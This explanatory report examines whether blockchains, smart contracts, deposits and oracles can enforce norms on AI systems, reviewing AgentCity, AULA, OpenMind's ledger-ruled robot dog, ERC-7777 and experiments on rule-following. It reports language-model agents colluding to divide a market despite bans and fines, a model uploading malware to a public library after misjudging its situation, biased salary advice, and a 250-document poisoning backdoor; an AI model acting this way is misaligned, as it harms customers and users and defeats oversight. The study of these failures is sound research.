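The guarantee covers only the money in the contract. The chatbot could still overspend with a company credit card, or buy something for 3,000 dollars on credit and pay it off over 30 days. It could also spend 100 dollars just before midnight and another 100 just after, which obeys the code but probably isn't what the members intended. If the budget were in ether, the limit would depend on an outsider to report the exchange rate.

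A prepaid bank card could impose the same limit. The contract's advantage is that neither a bank nor the company can quietly raise it, provided that nobody holds a key to replace the code. Other norms about payments and permissions work in a similar way and have similar gaps:

| Norm | What the contract can check | What it can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Spend no more than 100 dollars a day | Payments from the funds it holds | Spending from other accounts |
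| Pay only approved suppliers | Whether the recipient's address is on a list | Who controls that address |
| Get two people's approval for large payments | Whether two authorised keys have signed | Whether anyone read the request |
| Do not deceive users | Whether a judge has reported a violation | Whether the chatbot deceived anyone |

### A ban on deception

The norm "Do not deceive users" is much harder to enforce because the chatbot's conversations take place off-chain. The company could copy every conversation to the ledger, at great expense and with serious privacy problems, but the contract would still have to detect deception. A search for a phrase like "I am a human" would wrongly flag a chatbot quoting a film, and would miss one that implied it was human by telling a customer, "My colleagues and I have been at our desks since six."

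Whether a statement deceives someone depends on what that person already believes and what the speaker leaves out. On many definitions, it also depends on whether the speaker meant to mislead. A language model might be able to judge this, but running a large one inside a smart contract is impractical because every node on the network would have to repeat the calculation. The group would also have to trust the model's judgement.

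Someone outside the ledger would have to decide whether the chatbot had deceived a user, and the contract would then carry out the consequences.

### Handing the question to an oracle

Suppose the company deposits 50,000 dollars in a contract, and the group appoints an auditor as the oracle. When a user complains, the company gives the auditor a log of the conversation. The auditor reads it and sends the contract a signed verdict. If the verdict is "violation", the contract pays the user 5,000 dollars from the deposit.

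Under this arrangement, the company can't delay or refuse payment, as it might after losing an ordinary complaint. But the contract checks only the auditor's signature, so it will also carry out a false verdict. The auditor might depend on the company for future work, misread the conversation or have its signing key stolen, and the company might supply an edited log. Users therefore still have to trust the auditor's judgment and the company's evidence.

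Adding judges makes verdicts more accurate if the judges' mistakes are independent. If three such judges are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. If all three use the same AI model to read the logs, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the majority's accuracy may stay close to 90%. A company could still buy a verdict by bribing two of the three judges.

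Some blockchain projects let many people vote on disputed facts and reward those who answer correctly. *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?* describes such a scheme for deciding whether news stories are true. The contract can't check the answer independently, so it usually has to treat the majority's answer as correct, and voters do best by predicting how others will vote. In March 2025, a market on the betting site Polymarket, with about $7 million at stake, paid out as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States. The two countries didn't sign one until the end of April. Holders of a cryptocurrency had voted on the outcome. Polymarket acknowledged that the result contradicted its own guidance but gave no refunds.

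### Do strict duties suit strict code?

Some authors see a natural match between smart contracts and the ethics of Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher. Kant's central principle, the categorical imperative, is that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. *Kantian ethics in the age of Artificial Intelligence and robotics* lists other core elements of his ethics, including human dignity and the idea that humanity is an end in itself. Kant's duties apply whether or not obeying them has good results in a particular case, so they can look like rules a programmer could write down.

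Vieira, Stockman and Crocker (2020), in *Blockchain, Facebook and a Polygraph*, designed a lie detector for Facebook on this basis. Its registered users serve as the nodes of a blockchain, and a consensus procedure determines what goes on the ledger. Vieira and colleagues express Kant's ethics as four axioms. Under the first, an action can take place only if it would always occur, "regardless of individual circumstances". Stockman and Vieira (2022), in *Moral Machines*, likewise argue that Kant's philosophy fits the logic of computing well, especially on blockchains.

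A smart contract applies the same code to everyone who calls it, but that isn't enough to pass Kant's test, which asks whether a person could rationally want everyone to act on a principle. A program that charges customers double if they live in a poor district also applies the same code to everyone. Somebody has to answer Kant's question before writing any code. Another of the axioms rules out software that treats people as a means to an end, and a contract could not detect this from anything on a ledger.

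The two norms in the group's example also count against the supposed match. The contract can enforce the spending limit, which is an arbitrary number that people chose. It can't recognise a breach of the ban on deception, although the duty not to lie is among the strictest in Kant's ethics. Even if that duty has no exceptions, it can be hard to apply because somebody has to decide what counts as a lie.

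The proponents acknowledge some of these difficulties. Vieira and colleagues say that "truth" and "ethics" are hard to define, and Stockman and Vieira warn against building moral thinking into a machine from a single, "rather hard-lined philosophy". *Is Blockchain the Future of AI Alignment?*, which reviews both papers, also reports the objection that code may miss the nuances of real dilemmas. Kant argued in 1797 that lying is wrong even when a murderer asks where his intended victim is hiding. Few people would want a chatbot to follow that rule when a violent man asks for his former partner's address, although the chatbot could refuse to answer.

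Another Kantian, Sanwoolu (2025), argues in *Kantian deontology for AI* that AI systems lack practical judgement, but that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can do an equivalent job by taking morally important facts into account. If that is right, an AI system could follow Kantian principles, but the model would apply them and the contract would contribute very little.

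*Rightful Machines* (2022) proposes a narrower set of norms that may suit smart contracts better. It argues that autonomous machines should first follow what Kant called duties of right, which everyone could accept, because people disagree about how duties of virtue apply in particular cases. Property and agreements fall under duties of right, and smart contracts are good at transferring property under agreed conditions. But people also disagree about agreements, for example when a buyer says the goods arrived broken, and a smart contract would need an oracle to settle the dispute.

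### Why every rule has gaps

Context is a problem for any system of rules, Kantian or not. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the objectives that developers give AI systems to contracts between people. An employer can write down only some of what they want from a worker. A developer has the same difficulty with a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that these formulas are often "unintentionally and unavoidably" wrong. A formula may reflect what people want in the situations its designer considered but fail in others.

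Ideally, a contract would specify the right action in every possible situation. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) calls this a complete contingent contract. Nobody can write one for a job of any complexity. If 20 yes-or-no facts could affect what a chatbot ought to say, they could combine in 1,048,576 ways. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* summarises the usual reasons contracts are incomplete: people make mistakes, some terms are hard to enforce, and thinking through and drafting every clause takes effort. AI developers similarly make design errors, struggle to measure some of the things people value, and face high engineering costs.

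Human contracts work fairly well despite their gaps because law and culture help fill them. If a delivery contract doesn't mention floods, a court can ask what the parties would reasonably have expected, and most people will behave sensibly without going to court. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that researchers should study how to build AI systems that can draw on law and culture in the same way.

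A smart contract removes much of this support, because the network runs the code whether or not the result is reasonable. Even the spending limit has gaps. Suppose a supplier refunds 60 dollars in the afternoon. The members may never have discussed whether the chatbot can spend that money again the same day, but the code will either allow it or block it. Or suppose a storage company will delete customers' files at midnight unless it receives 150 dollars. An employee with the same limit would phone a manager, but the contract would refuse to pay.

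The members could let two people approve exceptions. This would bring back human judgement, but the two might misuse it. Whether the members need exceptions depends on how much harm a refusal can do. A contract that is occasionally too strict might be acceptable when an AI agent buys data, but could be dangerous when the agent orders medicine.

### How large a deposit has to be

A contract that can't prevent a violation may still be able to punish one by slashing a deposit, as Ethereum does with nodes that cheat. Suppose the company could gain 10,000 dollars by deceiving a group of customers, and there is a 5% chance that the judge will find out. The company should be deterred if its expected loss is greater than its gain:

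chance of detection × deposit > gain

0.05 × deposit > 10,000 dollars, so the deposit must exceed 200,000 dollars.

The required deposit rises quickly as detection becomes less likely:

| Chance of detection | Deposit needed to deter a gain of $10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | More than $20,000 |
| 20% | More than $50,000 |
| 5% | More than $200,000 |
| 1% | More than $1,000,000 |

The calculation assumes that the company is risk-neutral, so that a 5% chance of losing 200,000 dollars is as bad for it as a certain loss of 10,000. A smaller deposit might deter a cautious company, while a company that expected to go bankrupt anyway might not care about losing its deposit. The calculation also assumes that the company keeps its gain after losing the deposit. If it had to return the gain, a deposit of 190,000 dollars would be enough.

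The people setting the deposit also need to know how much the company would gain by cheating and how likely it is to be caught, and the company has good reason to hide both. The deposit must also account for repeated violations. If a single yearly audit has a 5% chance of exposing the company regardless of how often it cheats, 20 deceptions worth $10,000 each would require a deposit of more than $4 million.

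Large deposits are expensive for honest companies too. At an interest rate of 5%, tying up 200,000 dollars costs 10,000 dollars a year. A 1% chance each year that the judge wrongly finds a violation would add 2,000 dollars to the company's expected annual loss. A large company could afford this more easily than a small competitor. Rewarding accusers with a share of the confiscated money would improve detection, but it would also encourage false accusations.

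Finally, the penalty has to fall on whoever controls the model's behaviour. A language model doesn't own the deposit, so the company bears the loss and may then retrain the model or change its instructions. Only experiments can show whether the model itself behaves better when it learns that a violation will cost money.

### Rules that AI agents write

*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) is a design for an economy of AI agents that combines fixed code, deposits and human judges. The agents would belong to many people and companies, so no single owner could instruct them all. The design therefore divides power three ways. Agents write the operating rules as smart contracts, software carries them out, and people settle disputes and impose penalties.

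People write the founding contracts, which set the economy's purpose, its hard limits, and its procedures for voting, working and resolving disputes. Agents can't change these contracts. They write only the contracts for particular projects, which divide up the work and set budgets, deadlines and quality thresholds.

Suppose an agent proposes a plan for translating a technical manual. The plan needs five sponsors. The agents discuss it for up to three rounds and then vote to rank it against rival plans. Each agent has one vote, and at least 60% must take part. Software then checks whether the winning plan stays within budget, needs only skills that agents have, respects the separation of powers and arranges its tasks consistently. An agent supplied by the system turns the plan into a contract by filling in a template, and a final check compares the contract with the plan. Agents then bid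 for the work. The winning bidder must anchor a record of its work before anyone evaluates the result.

Ruan and Zhang say this makes unconstitutional rules "impossible, not merely punishable". That can be true only of properties the software can check. A plan to market a worthless investment, for example, could stay within budget, match the agents' skills and arrange its tasks perfectly. When the work is finished, the software can compare hashes if only one output is correct, and several agents can repeat an especially valuable task. Disputed outputs go to people, so a ban on deception would again depend on outside judges.

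The judges sit on a panel with a quorum of at least five. They can freeze an agent, take its owner's deposit or amend the constitution. Ruan and Zhang's condition for deterrence is similar to the calculation above, but also includes the share of the deposit that the panel takes. If the panel took half, the company in the earlier example would have to deposit more than $400,000.

The judges also have deposits. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing enough of them would cost 67% to 80% of a project's value, and conclude that bribery would be "economically irrational". But if a project is worth 100,000 dollars and each of its five judges has a deposit of 20,000, bribing four of them would cost about 80,000 dollars. An attacker who could steal the full value would still make a profit of about 20,000. The conclusion holds only if an attacker can steal less than the bribes cost, or if the design's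 other safeguards catch the bribery.

AgentCity has no experimental results yet. The main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four conditions, with ten runs of each. The first condition has no rules, the second puts norms into the agents' instructions, the third uses contracts, and the fourth adds deposits and simulated judges. Ruan and Zhang predict that agents in the complete system will finish more than 80% of their project milestones, compared with less than 40% without rules. A second experiment would use between 50 and 1,000 agents. So far, they have reported only a pilot with five agents and imitation contracts written in Python. They say the pilot confirmed that the experiment was feasible, but they give no measurements of how well the system worked.

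Comparing written instructions with contracts would be the most useful test for recorded norms, because it would show whether enforcement by code improves compliance. With ten runs of each condition, however, the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences. The simulated judges would also follow fixed decision rules, so the results would provide little evidence of how consistently real people would judge the agents.

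Whether AgentCity's rules count as human-agreed depends on the rule. People write the constitution, but those who provide the money define its purpose, and other owners accept it by joining, much as users accept a company's terms of service. Agents vote on the project rules. An owner with ten agents would have ten votes, and customers without an agent would have none. The owners might still approve of the results, since they can correct their agents and risk losing money if they don't. Ruan and Zhang's main claim is that if most owners act reasonably and control their own agents, the whole group will do what people want. The claim relies on an assumption about how most owners behave, similar to the honest majority that a blockchain needs.

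*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) is a companion working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Ruan acknowledges that more theory is needed on when all participants would accept decisions made through a DAO. The paper extends the same separation of powers to a global economy with its own cryptocurrency, NETX, which participants would deposit and could lose. Its main illustration, a financial settlement across several countries, is a design, not a trial. Ruan and Zhang both work for the NetX Foundation, so they have an interest in the system's success.

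### Legal contracts between people

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which would register each AI agent and link it to one or more identified legal persons, such as a company or an individual. Existing technical systems can show that an agent has permission to use a database, but not who is legally responsible for what it does there. The register is meant to record who is responsible.

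AULA would govern each agent with legal documents that software can also evaluate. The software would consult these documents while the agent was working, and a clause could refer to the legislation and court decisions then in force. The people responsible could also revoke the agent's authority. Code could compute a definite answer for some clauses, such as a spending limit, but others would require the software to interpret meaning. The software might misinterpret these, but the underlying agreement would still be between people who could go to court.

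In AgentCity, by contrast, the smart contract is meant to be the law itself. The difference matters most for rules like the ban on deception. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 case in which a passenger relied on an airline chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. A human judge takes far longer than a computer, but the tribunal could consider what the passenger had read and whether it was reasonable to believe it, which a smart contract could not have done.

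AULA also makes it clearer who has agreed. The people or companies that sign a contract have consented to its terms, at least legally. But a contract between a company and its software supplier does not show that the company's customers accept its norms. The 100 members would have to sign an agreement with the company, or persuade legislators to make their rule law.

Blycha and colleagues write that empirical validation and an analysis of possible attacks still need to be done. They also recognise that people may draft the documents badly. Some participants will stay outside the system, so they recommend that organisations admit only registered agents. A company could enforce that rule with a simple technical check before admitting an agent, much as the spending contract checks a payment before releasing the money.

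## Do AI systems follow the norms they are given from a ledger?

Smart contracts can't enforce most norms about behaviour, so AI systems have to follow these norms themselves. Language models often, but not always, obey written rules. The most relevant experiments don't show that storing the rules on a ledger makes any difference. The closest thing to a direct demonstration is a robot dog that read its rules from an Ethereum contract in 2024. Its developers reported that it behaved safely, but did not report comparing it with a robot that had no rules or one that read the same rules from an ordinary file.

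### From an Ethereum contract to a robot's legs

Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2024) wrote *A Paragraph is All It Takes* for OpenMind, a robot software company. The paper describes their work with the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The robot's software links several AI models that send one another short messages in English. People can read these messages to see how the robot reached a decision, and can influence the robot by adding rules in ordinary language.

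The rules that OpenMind publishes begin with the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, which put the safety of humans above obedience and self-protection. The company added that robots must be kind and respectful, and must stay at least 50 cm away from humans unless someone explicitly tells them otherwise. The distance rule reaches the robot's legs in five steps:

1. The software asks a computer on the Ethereum network for the rules. The contract returns a long string of digits and letters, which the software converts into English.
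2. The software adds the rules to the prompt, the text that a language model reads before it answers. The prompt also tells the model to behave like a dog that is friendly to humans.
3. One model describes the most interesting thing in the camera's view, and another transcribes what the microphone picks up. The software joins the results into a message such as "You see a person. You heard this: come here."
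4. A Llama language model on a remote server reads the rules and the message, then replies with simple commands such as "forward", "turn left" or "stretch".
5. Other software turns each command into a movement.

The ledger matters only in step 1. After that, the distance rule is a sentence in a prompt, which the model may not follow. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the rules "strongly influenced, but not deterministically controlled" the model's output. They usually set the model's temperature to 0.9. Temperature controls how much the answers vary at random, so at this setting the robot could move differently in the same situation. A temperature of zero would make the robot more predictable, but the robot might then make the same mistake every time.

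The distance rule would also be hard for the robot to follow for practical reasons. The model could keep the robot 50 cm away from a person only if it received data on how far away the person was. The software combined the sensor messages only once a second, and a robot walking at one metre per second covers twice the minimum distance in that time. OpenMind's *Configuration* guide advises developers to leave urgent tasks such as avoiding collisions to separate control programs. Such a program could stop the robot whenever a sensor measured less than 50 cm, without using a language model or a ledger.

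Fetching rules from a ledger can go wrong too. If the request fails, OpenMind's function returns nothing, so developers have to decide whether the robot should stop, use an old copy or carry on without rules. The company's example request also specifies version 2. To avoid missing version 3, a robot's software would have to check the contract for the latest version number first. The wording can also change slightly on the way. In OpenMind's example reply, the apostrophe in "doesn't" appears as a space and an unprintable character, and the software removes characters it can't print. The model will still interpret the sentence correctly, but a hash of the text it receives would not match a hash of the text on the ledger.

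Zhong and colleagues describe the rules as "immutably written into Ethereum", but OpenMind's documentation locates them on Holesky, a network for testing Ethereum software. Rules recorded there are useful only while somebody keeps the network running. In September 2025, the Ethereum Foundation announced that most of Holesky's remaining nodes would shut down two weeks after the Fusaka upgrade took effect there (*Holešky Testnet Shutdown Announcement*, 2025), and it scheduled that upgrade for 1 October (*Fusaka Testnet Announcement*, 2025). In March 2026, OpenMind's *Asimov Governance* page still listed the rules as being on Holesky. OpenMind has since updated, in at least one release, the address through which its governance software reaches Ethereum, so it may have moved the rules.

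### Why did the robot behave safely?

Zhong and colleagues report that the robot "consistently observed safe behaviors" and that the model's output often referred to its rules. They take this as evidence that rules in ordinary language can influence a robot. But they call the paper an interim report, and they don't say how many trials they ran, how long the robot operated or how often it came near a person.

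Without these figures, nobody can tell how reliable the robot was. If it met people 10 times and never came too close, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 encounters without a violation, it could still be as high as about 3%. A robot in a busy hospital might pass hundreds of people a day, so even 3% would be far too high.

The rules are also only one possible reason the robot behaved well. Its prompt told it to be a friendly dog, and developers usually train language models to avoid harming people. The commands that Zhong and colleagues mention are mostly harmless, and the robot couldn't bite anyone without a command for biting. They also asked people not to bring small animals such as cats, which might have complicated the robot's behaviour. A robot without Asimov's laws in its prompt might have behaved just as well under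 these conditions.

The friendly-dog instruction could also cause trouble. When the developers gave the model data from a laser sensor to help it avoid obstacles, it turned towards the obstacles instead. When asked why, it replied that it was trying to smell a dangerous object. That may not be the real reason, because language models can produce plausible but false explanations of their behaviour. The developers solved the problem by describing the situation more fully, for example telling the model that a human 32 cm away looked scared. At that distance, the robot would already be 18 cm closer than OpenMind's published rules allow.

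The developers could make such changes without touching the recorded rules, because the rest of the prompt was not on the ledger. Zhong and colleagues say even elementary school children could see how to turn the dog into a cat by changing one word. This makes the robot easy to customise, but somebody with access to the prompt could also change its behaviour while the rules on Ethereum stayed the same. Zhong and colleagues report that the robots resisted several attempts by onlookers to persuade them to misbehave, and expect people to keep trying.

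OpenMind's software would make a controlled test fairly easy. Its configuration file has a field for the robot's "laws and constitution", next to the setting that loads rules from Ethereum. Researchers could put the same text in either place, send the robot past people several hundred times, and measure how often it came within 50 cm:

| Comparison | What it would measure |
|---|---|
| No rules and rules from a local file | Whether the rules change the robot's behaviour |
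| Rules from a local file and the same rules from a ledger | Whether the ledger changes it |
| Rules from a ledger, with and without a statement that nobody can alter them | Whether the model responds to being told about the ledger |

The second comparison would probably show little difference, apart from the effects of delays and failed requests, because the model would read the same words either way. The ledger would help mainly when someone tried to change the rules. If an intruder deleted the distance rule from a local file, a robot that relied on that file would lose the rule, but one that fetched its rules from Ethereum would receive it again. However, an intruder who can edit that file can probably also edit the software that fetches the rules.

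### A draft standard for robot rules

*ERC-7777* (Liphardt, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) proposes a common format for contracts like the one the robot dog read. The format consists of two interfaces, which are lists of functions a contract has to provide.

The first interface, IUniversalIdentity, represents a robot. The contract lists the rules the robot has accepted and holds details such as its manufacturer, operator and serial number. It also holds a public key, while the matching private key stays inside the robot's hardware. Another party can check that it is dealing with the right robot by sending it a random number to sign. The second interface, IUniversalCharter, represents a community of humans and robots. It holds the community's rules and lets members join and leave. The recommended design allows only authorised users to change the rules or close the community.

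Suppose a hospital sets up a charter with the rule "A robot must keep a 1m distance from humans", an example from the draft. A delivery robot's owner adds the same rule to the robot's identity contract and applies to join. The charter then calls a function named checkCompliance. In the sample code on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals website, this function returns "true" if the owner has added the rule, without checking how the robot behaves.

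The sample identity contract has a separate record of whether the robot complies with each rule, which the owner can set to "true" or "false". But checkCompliance never reads this record, so a robot would pass even if its owner had marked it as breaking the rule. The code also lets applicants declare whether they are human or robot and assumes that humans comply, so a robot that registered as a human would skip the check. If the owner removed the distance rule after the robot joined, the charter would still list the robot as a member, even though a new compliance check would produce an error.

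The sample code is only an illustration, and the hospital could write stricter code. On a discussion forum, Liphardt and colleagues explained that checking compliance on the blockchain could be too complex or expensive. They want a trusted party, called an oracle, to check it elsewhere and record the result. In the hospital, the oracle would have to watch the robot in the corridors.

One forum commenter also asked how decentralised the system could be if an owner managed the rules. Liphardt and colleagues replied that they expected DAOs to manage charters, but that the standard lets developers decide. Another commenter thought the contracts were unnecessary because an AI agent with an ordinary blockchain account could already deal with other agents.

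In December 2025, ERC-7777 was still a proposal, with the status "Review". Under the Ethereum Improvement Proposals process, a draft becomes "Stagnant" after six months of inactivity. Discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum appears to have stopped in November 2024. On the forum, Liphardt and colleagues describe OpenMind's own use of the standard, with robot dogs in the San Francisco Bay Area. Symbiotic, a blockchain company, has described a plan to use slashing against the operators of OpenMind-connected robots that misbehave. A later draft standard, *ERC-8220*, would permanently record evaluations of whether an AI agent complies with a policy. These plans for recording or punishing violations provide no evidence about how often robots commit them.

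### A written ban and a system of fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence in *Institutional AI* on whether AI agents follow rules, because they compared several conditions and counted the results. They had language models run two competing firms that made the same two products. In each round, the firms chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose. Economists call this Cournot competition.

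Two firms can earn more in such a market by dividing it between them. Suppose the price of each product is 100 dollars minus one dollar for every unit of it that the two firms make. Firm 1 can make a unit of product A for 40 dollars and a unit of product B for 50, and Firm 2 has the opposite costs. If each firm chooses its most profitable quantities given what the other is making, both prices settle at about 63 dollars and each firm earns about 722 dollars a round. But if Firm 1 makes only A and Firm 2 makes only B, each can charge 70 dollars and earn 900 a round. Customers then pay more, and the firms can reach this arrangement without communicating.

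Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues told every agent to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. They scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), using two measures of market division: how far each firm specialised in one product and how far one firm dominated each product, both compared with the competitive result. In the example above, complete division would score 4.

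| Condition | What the agents received | Mean score | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No governance | Only the instructions for running a firm | 3.10 | 45 of 90 (50%) |
| Written ban | A notice forbidding collusion, market division and restricting output | 3.02 | 40 of 90 (44.4%) |
| Monitoring and penalties | Regular notices about their status, with warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5 of 90 (5.6%) |

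The written ban had little effect overall. A difference of five severe cases in 90 runs could easily be due to chance. The researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs. With the ban, the average score fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when Grok-4 Fast ran both firms, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when GPT-5 Mini did. Each pair had only 15 runs in each condition, so chance may explain some of this variation. Monitoring and penalties lowered the average score for all six pairs.

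The ban also contained conflicting instructions. It prohibited specialising in one product while leaving the other to a competitor, but it also required each firm to choose the quantities that would maximise its own profit. An agent that discovered the gains from specialising couldn't fully obey both. The models were smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' products, and more capable ones might handle such conflicts differently.

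In the condition with penalties, a program checked the firms' output against fixed thresholds. It could issue a warning, then impose fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200 dollars, and finally suspend a firm for several rounds. Firms could reduce their fines by earning credits for good behaviour. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 178 dollars a round, while a 35% fine on a profit of 900 dollars costs 315 dollars. A firm that expected this fine in more than about 56% of rounds would do better to compete.

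The agents did not always obey, even after they knew about the penalties. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspending firms 12 times. This is consistent with agents learning that collusion was expensive rather than accepting that it was wrong.

### The log's effect and the fines' effect

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' system had several features that advocates of ledgers want. At the start of each run with penalties, it produced a public file called a manifest, which listed the statuses a firm could have, the conditions for changing status and the penalty for each violation. The system could take only the actions in the manifest. It computed hashes of the manifest and kept an append-only log of the evidence and every action it took. Somebody who doubted a fine could use the log to find the evidence and the rule behind it.

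Although the researchers call the manifest and log immutable, they don't describe putting either on a blockchain. They say a program enforced the manifest "rather than smart contracts". They call the part of the program that detected collusion an Oracle, but it analysed results from a simulated market and didn't report anything to a smart contract. The experiment is therefore evidence about published rules with automatic penalties, and only indirectly about ledgers.

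It also can't show whether the log changed the agents' behaviour. Every run with a log also had monitoring, fines and regular notices, while runs with the written ban had none of these. The improvement could have come from any of these features or a combination. The fines are a more likely cause than the log, because agents would have had the same reason to avoid them if the program had kept its records in an ordinary database.

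To separate the effects of the log and the fines, researchers would need four conditions: neither, the log alone, fines alone, and both. If severe collusion occurred in 5% of runs both with fines alone and with fines plus the log, the log would not have improved compliance. It might still help a firm challenge an unfair fine.

The notices may have changed firms' behaviour separately from the fines. They listed a firm's total fines, stated whether its competitor was under review, and included advice to "diversify across commodities". Following this advice would directly lower a firm's collusion score. A condition with the same notices but no fines would show how much the advice contributed. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also used trial runs to choose the penalties before the main experiment, but the ban was a fixed text. A better-written ban might have worked better, though probably not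 as well as the fines.

Another weakness is that the score measures how firms divide the market, not whether customers pay too much. If each firm in the example above made 15 units of each product, the price would be 70 dollars, the same as when they divide the market completely, and each firm would earn 750 dollars instead of 722. But the run would score 0, because neither firm specialises or dominates a product. The monitoring program might still detect this arrangement, because it also looks for firms whose quantities stay too similar. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to get around fixed thresholds, and they recommend tests with more firms and with direct communication between them.

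Ruan and Zhang's planned AgentCity experiment would have the same problem. If smart contracts worked better than written norms, the reason might be the enforcement rather than the blockchain. Ruan and Zhang could test this by adding a condition in which an ordinary server enforced the same rules.

### When models break published constitutions

Some AI companies already publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic published an 84-page constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, and Microsoft published a code of conduct for its AI on 14 September. Anyone can compare the models' behaviour with these documents, which provides evidence from outside the laboratory.

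The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports on a panel discussion with Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's internal think tank. Kingsland said he would not claim that Claude follows something "100 percent of the time" just because it is in Claude's constitution. He suggested a competition to find cases where Claude broke it, so that Anthropic could improve its guidance.

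One such case came from a report that Anthropic released in the summer. Its Mythos 5 model wrongly concluded that it was using a simulated internet and uploaded malware to a public software library to complete a task. Someone caught the malware and took it down within an hour. According to the *Gazette*, the upload arguably violated one of the constitution's "hard constraints", the rules that Claude is supposed to follow in every situation. The problem was the model's mistake about its situation, not the wording of the rule, so a permanent copy of the rule on a blockchain would not have helped. Cutting off the model's access to the real internet would have prevented the upload.

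In another incident, Yemeni soldiers used Claude to help design missile-guidance software, and Anthropic banned the accounts involved. These cases show that publishing rules does not guarantee compliance, but not how often Claude breaks its constitution, which would require counting violations in a known number of conversations. Kingsland's competition wouldn't measure that rate either, because participants would deliberately look for failures. Anthropic could get a better estimate by checking a random sample of ordinary conversations, although it might miss rare but very serious violations.

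Some violations are hard to recognise even with a complete record of a conversation. Kingsland said Anthropic's researchers are most scared of a model that says one thing and thinks another. Discrimination can also be invisible in a single answer. The psychologist Mahzarin Banaji described a 2024 study in which her laboratory asked language models for career advice and hinted at the user's gender only through the greeting, "hi!!" for a woman and "yo" for a man. The models suggested nursing and teaching to women, and engineering and detective work to men. They also advised women to ask for $9,000 less in salary than men.

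The study is older than the Anthropic and Microsoft documents, so it doesn't test whether models follow them, but both documents warn against discrimination. A woman who received the lower salary figure wouldn't know that a man would have received a higher one. An auditor might also find nothing wrong with her conversation, even if a ledger proved that nobody had altered it. To detect the violation, the auditor would have to ask the model the same question many times with different greetings and compare the answers.

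## Can a ledger prove which norms an AI system was built and run under?

A ledger can help prove that a norm existed by a certain date. Other tools, such as secure hardware and cryptographic proofs, are needed to show that a company trained a model on the norm or ran the model under it, and they work without a blockchain. None of these tools can settle whether a chatbot obeyed a norm like the 100 members' rule, because somebody has to interpret what the chatbot wrote.

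Suppose a customer complains that the company's chatbot passed itself off as a person. The company replies that its chatbot follows the norm "The assistant must tell users that it is an AI". This could mean four different things:

1. The group published this text.
2. The company trained this model on it.
3. This model, with the norm in its prompt, produced the answer that the customer received.
4. The answer complied with the norm.

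Anchoring supports only the claim that the norms were published, because the ledger entry would be the same if the company had never opened the file.

### Repeating parts of the training

Developers train a model in many small steps. In each one, software takes a batch of examples, measures the model's errors and slightly adjusts its weights. Jia and colleagues proposed in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) that developers record this process so that someone else can repeat parts of it. For the chatbot, it could work like this:

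1. The company hashes the training data, including the norm and any examples written to teach it. It also hashes the code, the starting weights and the random numbers that determine the order of the data.
2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and hashes each copy.
3. When training ends, an auditor picks some of the intervals between checkpoints at random. The auditor repeats the training in each chosen interval and compares the result with the company's next checkpoint.

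The company has to commit to all its hashes before the auditor chooses which parts to check. Otherwise, it could do honest work only on those parts. Anchoring the hashes on a ledger is one way to show that they existed before the auditor chose.

If the company secretly used different data in 10 of 1,000 training intervals, an auditor who repeats 50 intervals has about a 40% chance of picking at least one of the 10. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to repeat about 260, roughly a quarter of the training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, put the computing cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, so repeating a quarter would cost about $1.4 million. In 2025, it reported that the further training that produced its R1 reasoning model had cost only about $294,000. Developers usually teach a chatbot its rules at this later stage, so an auditor could save money by checking only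 that part, but would then have to take the earlier stages on trust.

Small changes to the training data can change how a model behaves. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish whenever their input contained a certain phrase. Roughly the same number was enough for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). A company could fit 250 documents into very few intervals, so a spot check would probably miss them.

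Repeating a training run also rarely gives exactly the same weights, because computer chips round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. The auditor therefore has to accept small differences, and later researchers showed that cheats could exploit this tolerance to make false records pass. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed stronger checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* and tested them on small language models. One check relies on a model fitting recent training examples unusually well, so a checkpoint should do this for the data that the company says it has just used.

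The auditor needs the training data and the checkpoints, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, and everyone else has to trust the auditor's report. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid both problems by showing, without revealing the data, that the company did the calculation correctly, but it takes far too much computation for training a large language model. Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported in 2024 that their system, Kaizen, took 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million parameters. Language models often have thousands of times as many parameters and take many thousands of steps to train.

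Even a perfect proof of training would show only that certain data produced certain weights. The model might have learned little from the norm, or the company might have trained it on other examples that taught the opposite. The company could also privately train a second model and give that one to its customers.

### Attestation by secure hardware

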